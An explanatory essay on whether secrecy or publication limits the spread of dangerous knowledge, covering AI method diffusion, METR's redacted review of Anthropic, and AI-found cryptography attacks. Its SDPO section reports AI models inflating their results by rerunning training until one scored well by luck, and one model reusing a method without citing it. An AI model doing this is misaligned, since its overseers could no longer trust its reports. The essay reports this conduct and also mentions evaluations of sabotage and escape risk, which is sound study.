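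If the design was sound, secrecy about how to design a simple atomic bomb could by then delay a competent team by only about three person-years. The experiment is weaker evidence of how quickly a country could have built one. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, points out that the physicists didn't have to produce plutonium, cast the explosives or safely assemble the device. They also concluded that they couldn't design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, so some nuclear secrets were still well protected.

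This was a single team and may not have been typical. A foreign team might have been larger and better at engineering, but it might not have had a library like Livermore's. The physicists also started almost 20 years after Hiroshima and the Smyth Report, when everyone knew that atomic bombs worked and roughly how countries made the material for them. A team in 1940 would have faced a much harder problem.

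### Rediscovering an AI training method

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a version of this experiment with AI models in place of the physicists. It tested whether AI agents, models that can plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, could match a human discovery they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

The discovery was a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which researchers had published in January. The usual methods for training a model on coding or mathematics give it a single score for each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that this score contains little information about where the model went wrong, although useful text, such as an error message, is often available. SDPO turns this text into a much more detailed training signal.

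Epoch chose two models whose training data predated the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and asked each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had no internet access, but each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for about four months. Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement from SDPO but made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and Sol seemed to have achieved it by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

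Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck. Fable 5's notes described this as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". A company testing whether its AI could rediscover a rival's secret would therefore have to check the answer carefully, or it might underestimate the secret's value.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the human researchers' result.

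Knowing the method probably helped Astra, but Astra was also a newer and more capable model, so the test can't separate the two causes. The test also covered only one discovery, and the models worked without human help. A rival laboratory would have experts directing the agents, and it wouldn't need to find SDPO if another method worked as well.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a related study with two unpublished papers. AI agents received each paper's main research question and did all the engineering without help, but the people who had written the papers rejected both results. A group that learns what question a secret project is working on may therefore still struggle to answer it with AI alone, at least with the models of mid-2026.

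### How much a published paper gives away

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, to test whether other people can use a published finding when the laboratory keeps the code. The researchers gave AI agents each paper and whatever its authors had released, and asked them to reproduce one central result. They chose the cheapest experiment that still supported the paper's main claim.

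| What the authors had released | What the agent had to do | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% |
| No code, but the data were public | Write the program from the paper's description | 15% |

Withholding the code seems to make a finding much harder to use. But each row covers different papers, and the papers without code may have been harder to reproduce for other reasons. Salunkhe and colleagues also tested only four models, which didn't include the strongest available.

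Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time they were allowed, so lack of computing power wasn't the main obstacle. The most common mistake was to write the whole program without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Human researchers did better in an earlier project that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, reproducing 162 of 255 machine-learning papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code.

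*PaperBenchX* (2026) tested stronger models on 93 tasks from several sciences. The best, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the available marks on average but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results. The models' average marks varied widely by subject, from 34% for research on radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. A group that relied on AI to copy a published method would often complete much of the work but need an expert to finish it.

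This protection may not last. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites results from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun code that researchers have released. On the hardest tasks, the best agent of 2024 scored 21%, while a model released in late 2025 scored 78%, and the organisers declared the test solved. Writing a program from a description is harder, but a laboratory that publishes a dangerous method without code can't assume that today's success rates will hold next year.

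Papers also leave out things that their authors know. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) compared agents given ordinary research materials with agents given fuller records designed for AI to read. Both groups worked on the same 15 papers, which makes the comparison fairer than one between different papers. The fuller records led to better results on eight papers, worse results on two and equal results on five. If the records made no difference, one group or the other would still do better on at least eight of the ten untied papers about 11% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the differences gives 2.8%, so the advantage is probably real, but 15 papers is a small sample.

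### The harm that secrecy prevents

Most of these studies measure what inventors lose through secrecy, or how hard a finding is to recreate. Very few measure how much harm secrecy prevents, which is what the proliferation claim is about. Among the historical studies, Gross's came closest, but he could show only that inventions stayed out of print. He could not count the weapons that Germany or Japan would have built with them.

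Software is one of the few fields where researchers can compare attacks with defences directly. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on a study that followed both for 15 months. Attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of those months, and defenders were ahead in the other six. Depending on when it was released, exploit code (a working program that attacks a flaw) could give either side the advantage. We can't tell from these figures how many attacks would have happened if nobody had released the code.

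An organisation that handles many software flaws could get a better answer by experiment. It could choose at random whether to publish the details of each minor flaw 30 or 90 days after the patch, then compare the number of attacks in the two groups. It would be unethical to randomise the publication of a method for making a dangerous virus.

Even without ethical limits, rare disasters are hard to study. Suppose that publishing a certain kind of paper creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use it to cause a disaster. If researchers followed 100 such papers for ten years, they would have about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of seeing no disasters. They might then conclude that the papers were harmless, although the expected number of disasters was one.

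## How fast AI methods spread and how much AI companies disclose

Researchers can measure how long other developers take to match a company that keeps its methods secret, though they can't run a controlled trial of publishing frontier AI methods. They usually compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight ones. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind by one measure. Some other measures give a gap of about six to nine months.

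### How far behind the open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days between the first public availability of a closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had been available for 64 days. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

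Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5% of these trials. This is a lenient standard, and the average gap would be six months if the open-weight model's main score had to be higher. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

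These figures also roughly indicate how far Chinese developers trail American ones, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In Epoch's data for spring 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, slightly above the 149.1 of Qwen 3.6 Plus, which the Chinese company Alibaba offered only as a service. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

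Other researchers have made similar comparisons with different tests. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open models, used the length of the tasks that models can complete in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Dborin averaged the gaps on 18 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* separated public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, from private ones. Barry looked only at cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

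| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall ability on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
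| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The longer gap on private benchmarks suggests that some of the apparent catching up comes from optimizing for public benchmarks. Epoch thinks that developers of open-weight models may work harder to raise their public scores, so its estimate of the gap may be too low. The cybersecurity result matters more to the proliferation claim than the overall averages do, because a model can be good at mathematics without being much use for breaking into computer networks.

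It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. *How far behind are open models?* found it smallest around January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a single index, puts it near ten months in December 2024 and at two to three and a half months since then. Dborin extended a trend line from one index until the gap reached zero, on 3 December 2026, but he doubted the forecast because his average of 18 benchmarks was almost flat. Raschka, using a different index, measured a gap of 93 days on that same date. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that no fixed set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years, because the abilities that define the frontier keep changing.

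The gap in ability between open and closed models can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models could complete was doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months meant they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

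All these measurements count from a closed model's public release, so they leave out the time when only its developer could use it. For instance, OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, but Epoch's data give its release date as 16 April 2025. A competitor that matched o3 the day after its release would have been measured as one day behind, although OpenAI had had the model for at least 117 days before releasing it.

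### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

A gap in scores doesn't show whether or how a method spread. The clearest case is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of its o1 model. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It published graphs showing that scores rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. But it didn't describe the training in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

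DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a paper that explained its method. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the closed models, which is exactly the time between the two releases. The core of DeepSeek's method was surprisingly simple:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question in mathematics or programming.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
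3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each reward. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, before some rescaling.
4. It then adjusts the model to make answers like the above-average ones more likely.

This method alone raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 16% to 71% on an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek added further training stages for R1, mainly to make its reasoning readable and the model more useful for other tasks.

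DeepSeek had published this way of comparing answers in February 2024, seven months before o1. Moonshot announced a reasoning model with a similar training method in the same week as R1. Both companies seem to have been close already and to have rediscovered the approach independently, although OpenAI had helped them by revealing that it worked and that spending more on it improved the results. Keeping the method secret gave OpenAI about four months before a public equal appeared. Its lead might have lasted longer if it had also kept the result secret, but then it would have had no product to sell.

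*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) counts DeepSeek's R1 as having surpassed OpenAI's o1. But DeepSeek had not caught up with OpenAI, which had announced o3 a month before R1's release.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more recent example. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 in about half the time DeepSeek took to match o1, though Anthropic hadn't published a recipe for its model. Moonshot may have rediscovered Anthropic's methods or reached the same score in a different way. Keeping a method secret gives a developer no more protection if rivals can find a substitute than if they can copy it.

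### How methods get out

Published papers seem to help most those readers who are some way behind the frontier. Soon after the R1 paper appeared, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced its main effect in a small model on a simple number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. They could not have learned the technique from OpenAI's announcement alone, but their model was far less capable than R1. For companies already working on reasoning, the paper probably saved months of trial and error at most.

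Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the full training-data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A competitor can download such a model, read its paper, and still be unable to make a similar one.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers, some of whom had worked on o1. The following April Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released a month earlier. The new staff probably helped, but Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres and their computers, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from what the researchers knew.

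Another way to catch up is to train a model on a stronger model's answers, which developers call distillation. In DeepSeek's paper, its published method, reinforcement learning, brought a small model to 47% on the mathematics competition, while training the same model on R1's answers brought it to 73%. Access to a good model's reasoning can therefore help a small developer more than knowing how that model was trained. This is presumably one reason OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models for distillation. DeepSeek later said that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages that may have contained AI-written text. Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company in February 2026.

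If those accusations are right, some of the measured catching up had little to do with published research, and withholding papers would not have stopped it. But the accusers have a commercial interest in this explanation, and distillation can't explain how a company gets ahead of the model it is copying.

Theft is the hardest route to measure because victims may not notice it or may not disclose it. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and read employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. The hacker reportedly didn't reach the systems where the company builds its models, but learning which experiments had failed could still save a rival a good deal of money.

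AI systems may soon make independent rediscovery easier. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with no published solution. According to notes headed *METR*, the model found four of the five key insights, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, build and test what the model discovered. But the model judged ideas poorly and was too confident in its conclusions. In Epoch's harder test, neither of the two models that hadn't seen SDPO came close to matching it.

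This evidence doesn't allow an exact estimate of how much publication speeds the spread of AI methods. The o1 case suggests that publication gets methods to a handful of well-funded companies months sooner. It makes a larger difference to universities and small companies, which can't hire away a rival's staff and are unlikely to rediscover a method quickly.

### How far computing power holds followers back

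A group that has the method still needs to train a model with it. DeepSeek estimated that renting the computers would have cost about $5.6 million for the final training of V3, the model R1 was built on, and another $294,000 for R1's reasoning training. Neither figure includes salaries or most of the earlier experiments. Many companies could afford the total, but most university laboratories and criminal gangs could not. Because DeepSeek had also released V3's weights, anyone who wanted to add reasoning to V3 could avoid the $5.6 million expense.

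Later followers have also managed with much less computing power than the leaders. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 calculations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, is 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many, though Epoch calls that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. If Moonshot learned from other models' answers, it relied partly on computing power that someone else had paid for.

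Progress over a longer period is clearer. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, was trained with about a fifth as many calculations as GPT-4, from 2023, but scored 146, against 126 for GPT-4's first version. Better methods, better data and training material from stronger models made up for the fewer calculations several times over. A group that lacks the computing power to use a method when it appears may therefore be able to use it within two or three years.

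Publication doesn't easily break the leading companies' hold on the frontier, partly because they can use the same improvements on far more computers. They may also have data that no paper can pass on. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, points to training models continuously on users' reactions, which favours companies with many users. An earlier issue of the newsletter describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

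Publication has done more to spread older AI capabilities than to close the gap in current ones. This weakens the argument that publication prevents monopoly if a short lead is enough to gain lasting power, but not if people only need tools good enough to do without the leading companies. A six-month delay helps against proliferation risk if defenders can fix the relevant weakness in that time, but does little if the fix takes ten years.

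### What companies have stopped publishing

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety.

Google later became more cautious too. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing interviews with current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers. "Strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and authors had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to advancing AI research and that its staff could still publish.

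A six-month embargo is longer than the four-month gap Epoch measured, so by the time the paper appears, the best open-weight developers may already have matched the model it helped build. Everyone else can still learn from the paper, and outsiders can check the work, but it will do little to keep the leading companies level with one another.

Counting a company's papers is a poor way to detect this kind of change. A laboratory could still publish 500 papers a year while holding back the ten that its competitors most want to read. Iaria and colleagues found that when the First World War cut scientists off from foreign research, the harm came disproportionately from missing the very best of it. The ten withheld papers could therefore matter more than the 500 published.

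*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they tell the public about their main models, including training data, computing power and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the latest edition (December 2025).

Some of that fall comes from changes to the index, which added harder questions and covered several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports and worked closely with the researchers also scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect effort. The three most open companies sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than ordinary users do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid a bad score but have little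 reason to aim for a very good one.

A company could score well on this index while keeping every important research method secret, or publish a method in full while saying little about its data or customers. The detection half of the anti-monopoly claim depends more on the disclosures the index measures, and the monopoly half depends more on published papers.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders learn little from either kind of disclosure about models that a company uses only internally. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely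 too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public sentence was literally true of that indicator, but few readers would have guessed how close the indicator was to the line. The number two also mattered because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and where AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning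 threshold.

For this review, METR investigated Anthropic in unusual depth. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied scores for unreleased models and figures on staffing and the computing power used for training, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

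Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On the main index the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

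METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration in AI R&D and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Readers have to take both conclusions largely on trust. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

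Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument for them is plausible, since knowing which kind of training had sped up might tell a competitor where to spend its money. But outsiders can't judge how much the details would have helped a competitor. The redactions also protect Anthropic from criticism of its safety claims, whatever the company's motive.

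### What the public could check

In this case, checking Anthropic's rate of progress depended mostly on privileged access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that they had made one sudden jump but otherwise improved at the old rate. The internal models' scores made that explanation much harder to defend, but nobody outside the company had those scores until METR's investigation.

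Publication still made the finding useful, because Anthropic had published its threshold and its August claim, which gave METR something definite to test. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report. From the public version and the published policy, she concluded in a post that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

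Cotra could also work out what the headline figure implied. A model's ability depends on training methods and computing power, so if progress doubles while computing power grows no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. She allowed for two to three times. She then assumed that finding new methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computers for experiments. In that simple model, progress on methods rises with the square root of researchers' work, so that work must increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Outsiders can dispute her assumptions, but they can't check the starting figure against the evidence METR relied on most.

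Anthropic's earlier reports had fewer redactions. METR (2026) found only five in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, four of them to protect intellectual property, and considered nearly all of them correctly labelled. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it notes in the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to give Anthropic a veto over their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but the company removed nothing.

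The heavy redactions came when METR asked how fast the company's research was moving. Evidence about the pace of research might often show a competitor how to build a better model, while evidence that a model behaves safely seldom does. Outside evaluators will therefore find it hardest to publish evidence about the pace of research, the question that matters most to people who fear one company pulling far ahead.

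METR has also criticised Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing with its conclusion. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section didn't adequately support its claim of low risk, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material METR had seen, including survey questions and internal monitoring results. A reader without that material could have noticed the weak argument but couldn't have judged whether the private evidence made up for it.

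METR saw the evidence because Anthropic invited it to. A company with more to hide could refuse, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if it takes no money. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would let legislators examine the evidence without giving it to other developers. The public would still have to rely on the legislators' judgement, but the legislators wouldn't need the company's permission to see the evidence.

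## AI-found weaknesses in encryption, 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published in full its AI-found attacks on HAWK and a shortened version of AES. The NSA later asked the leading American AI companies to pause this kind of research, according to anonymous sources. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping their methods for attacking cryptography in real use secret.

### The attacks published in July

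Experts had reviewed the HAWK signature scheme for two years when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better way to attack it. The researcher directing the model wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Recovering a key from the smallest version of HAWK now takes about 2^38 steps instead of 2^64, which is 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers could restore its strength by doubling its key size, but that would reduce its efficiency, which was its main attraction.

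The attack on AES was less important. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the model attacked a version with only seven. Its attack improved on the best earlier one by a factor of 200 to 800, but an attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice. The model found the attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct, because nobody could test it by running it.

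Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and sent advance copies of its results to the US government and industry partners. It then released the papers and used NIST's public mailing list to announce the attack. This was an easy case for coordinated disclosure because no one was using HAWK, so no one had to replace it. Anthropic wrote that researchers should consider what to do if a model broke a code in use, and that academics, government and industry should all help decide.

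### Post-quantum cryptography and recorded messages

A large enough quantum computer could quickly solve the mathematical problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the traditional public-key systems, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. NIST has been publishing standards for it since 2024, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

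Both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On a flat grid, for example, you can reach every point with whole-number coordinates by combining the simple steps (1, 0) and (0, 1), or the awkward steps (5, 7) and (7, 10). Suppose someone hides the point (3, 2) by moving it slightly, to (3.2, 1.9). With the simple steps, you round each coordinate and get (3, 2) back. With the awkward steps, you need 18.7 of the first and −12.9 of the second to reach the moved point, and rounding those to 19 and −13 takes you to the wrong point, (4, 3). The private key is like the simple steps and the public key is like the awkward ones. The mistake is easy to correct on a flat grid, but no one knows a practical way to correct it in hundreds of dimensions.

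Organisations can't wait for a quantum computer before they switch to post-quantum encryption. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* (2026), the NSA says America's adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If a hospital switches at the end of 2030 and its records must stay private for 20 years, its old encryption has to hold until 2050. Switching sooner protects future messages, but no one can re-encrypt a copy that a spy has already made. Signatures are less urgent, because forging the old kind is usually useless once everyone has stopped accepting it.

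A mathematical shortcut that works on ordinary computers would have the same effect as a quantum computer and might arrive much earlier. CyberScoop reported that the government had been aiming to finish its migration by 2035. In March 2026 Google moved its recommended deadline to 2029, according to Sabin's *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (2026).

### The lattice papers

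On 30 November, after days of rumours about a breakthrough in code-breaking, Anthropic published new results on lattices, including a faster method for attacking some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts.

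CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The panel found that the method needs a quantum computer and, against the actual standards, takes vastly more work than attacks that are already infeasible. Even 2^1000 operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

The result still matters because the method's cost grows slowly as lattices get bigger. Suppose that an old attack takes 2^*n* steps, where *n* is the size of each building block, and a new one takes *n*^(100 × log₂ *n*). These formulas are invented, but they show the pattern:

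| Size of each block (*n*) | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^6,400 steps |
| About a million | About 2^1,000,000 steps | 2^40,000 steps |

The new attack is far worse when *n* is 256, the value NIST's standards use, and far better when *n* is a million. The standards gain strength by using more blocks, not a larger *n*, so they don't reach the sizes where the attack would help. But CIRG expects others to improve the attack, and doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards.

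The panel advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum codes, to combine codes that rely on different mathematics, and to make each one easy to replace. It could be this specific because it had the papers. It also asked AI companies to share what they had tried without success.

### The reported pauses

The fullest account of the pauses is a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which relies on two anonymous sources. Other outlets had reported parts of it earlier. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) credits The Information with the first report about OpenAI and The New York Times with the report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop.

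| Report | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has paused its cryptography research since October | One of Reuters' anonymous sources | Anthropic didn't reply to Reuters |
| Google's cryptography research came almost to a standstill in November | Reuters' two anonymous sources | Google didn't reply |
| OpenAI has paused too | The same sources, and earlier press reports | OpenAI pointed to its joint statement with Anthropic |
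| The NSA asked for the pauses | The same sources, and VandeHei, who says the administration asked but names no source | The NSA didn't say whether it had asked |

These reports may share some of the same sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. VandeHei also wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic sent its lattice results to outside experts in mid-November, weeks into the reported pause. That doesn't contradict the report, because Anthropic could have done the research earlier, or the pause might not have covered lattice work.

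Pausing the research goes further than banning publication because it leaves spies with no new findings to steal, but it also stops the company from learning which encryption methods are weak.

### The December warning and the joint statement

On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some codes now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The government said separately that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

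Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call to upgrade. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal", according to Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026). Some of these companies therefore knew more about the threat than the public did.

The NSA didn't name the companies that had made the discoveries or the codes at risk. As Sabin noted, it also didn't say whether the discoveries went beyond what was already public. Readers could have assumed it meant the lattice papers, published two days earlier. That assumption would have given them a reason to distrust the codes the NSA wanted them to adopt.

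Anthropic and OpenAI cleared this up on 5 December, writing that the weaknesses didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. Their researchers had found them separately "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and wouldn't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They would also migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

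The severity of the weaknesses is less certain. VandeHei reports that the companies haven't broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. That is consistent with the joint statement, but he doesn't name a source. On 7 December The New York Times identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. Most secure web connections use it, and so does bitcoin, whose price fell sharply after the government's warning.

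Withholding the methods did less harm to defenders here than it often would. A bank would replace both RSA and elliptic curves with the same post-quantum standards, so it can act without knowing which one has the flaw or how the attack works. But it can't judge how much to spend on moving quickly. A bank that could finish in 2029 at normal cost, or in 2027 at three times the cost, needs to know how likely an attack is before 2029. Only the companies, the government and the people they have briefed can make an informed estimate.

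### The rules the NSA is reportedly weighing

Geo News reports that the NSA has shared three proposals with AI companies. Reuters couldn't find out whether they would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

One proposal would require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances to do sensitive cryptography research. Companies would have to reserve this work for Americans or seek exemptions for their many foreign experts. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Researchers who got clearances would usually also have to submit their later writing for review.

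Under another option, AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. This would affect people who have no dealings with the NSA, including academics. It would also be easy to apply, because a company can change its model's behavior for everyone on the same day.

The NSA also wants to see significant findings first, so that it has time to protect government systems and judge how dangerous publication would be. But the agency also breaks foreign codes, so it might have a reason to delay a repair. There is no public evidence that it has delayed any repair in response to the 2026 findings, and its December warning told people to abandon the affected codes.

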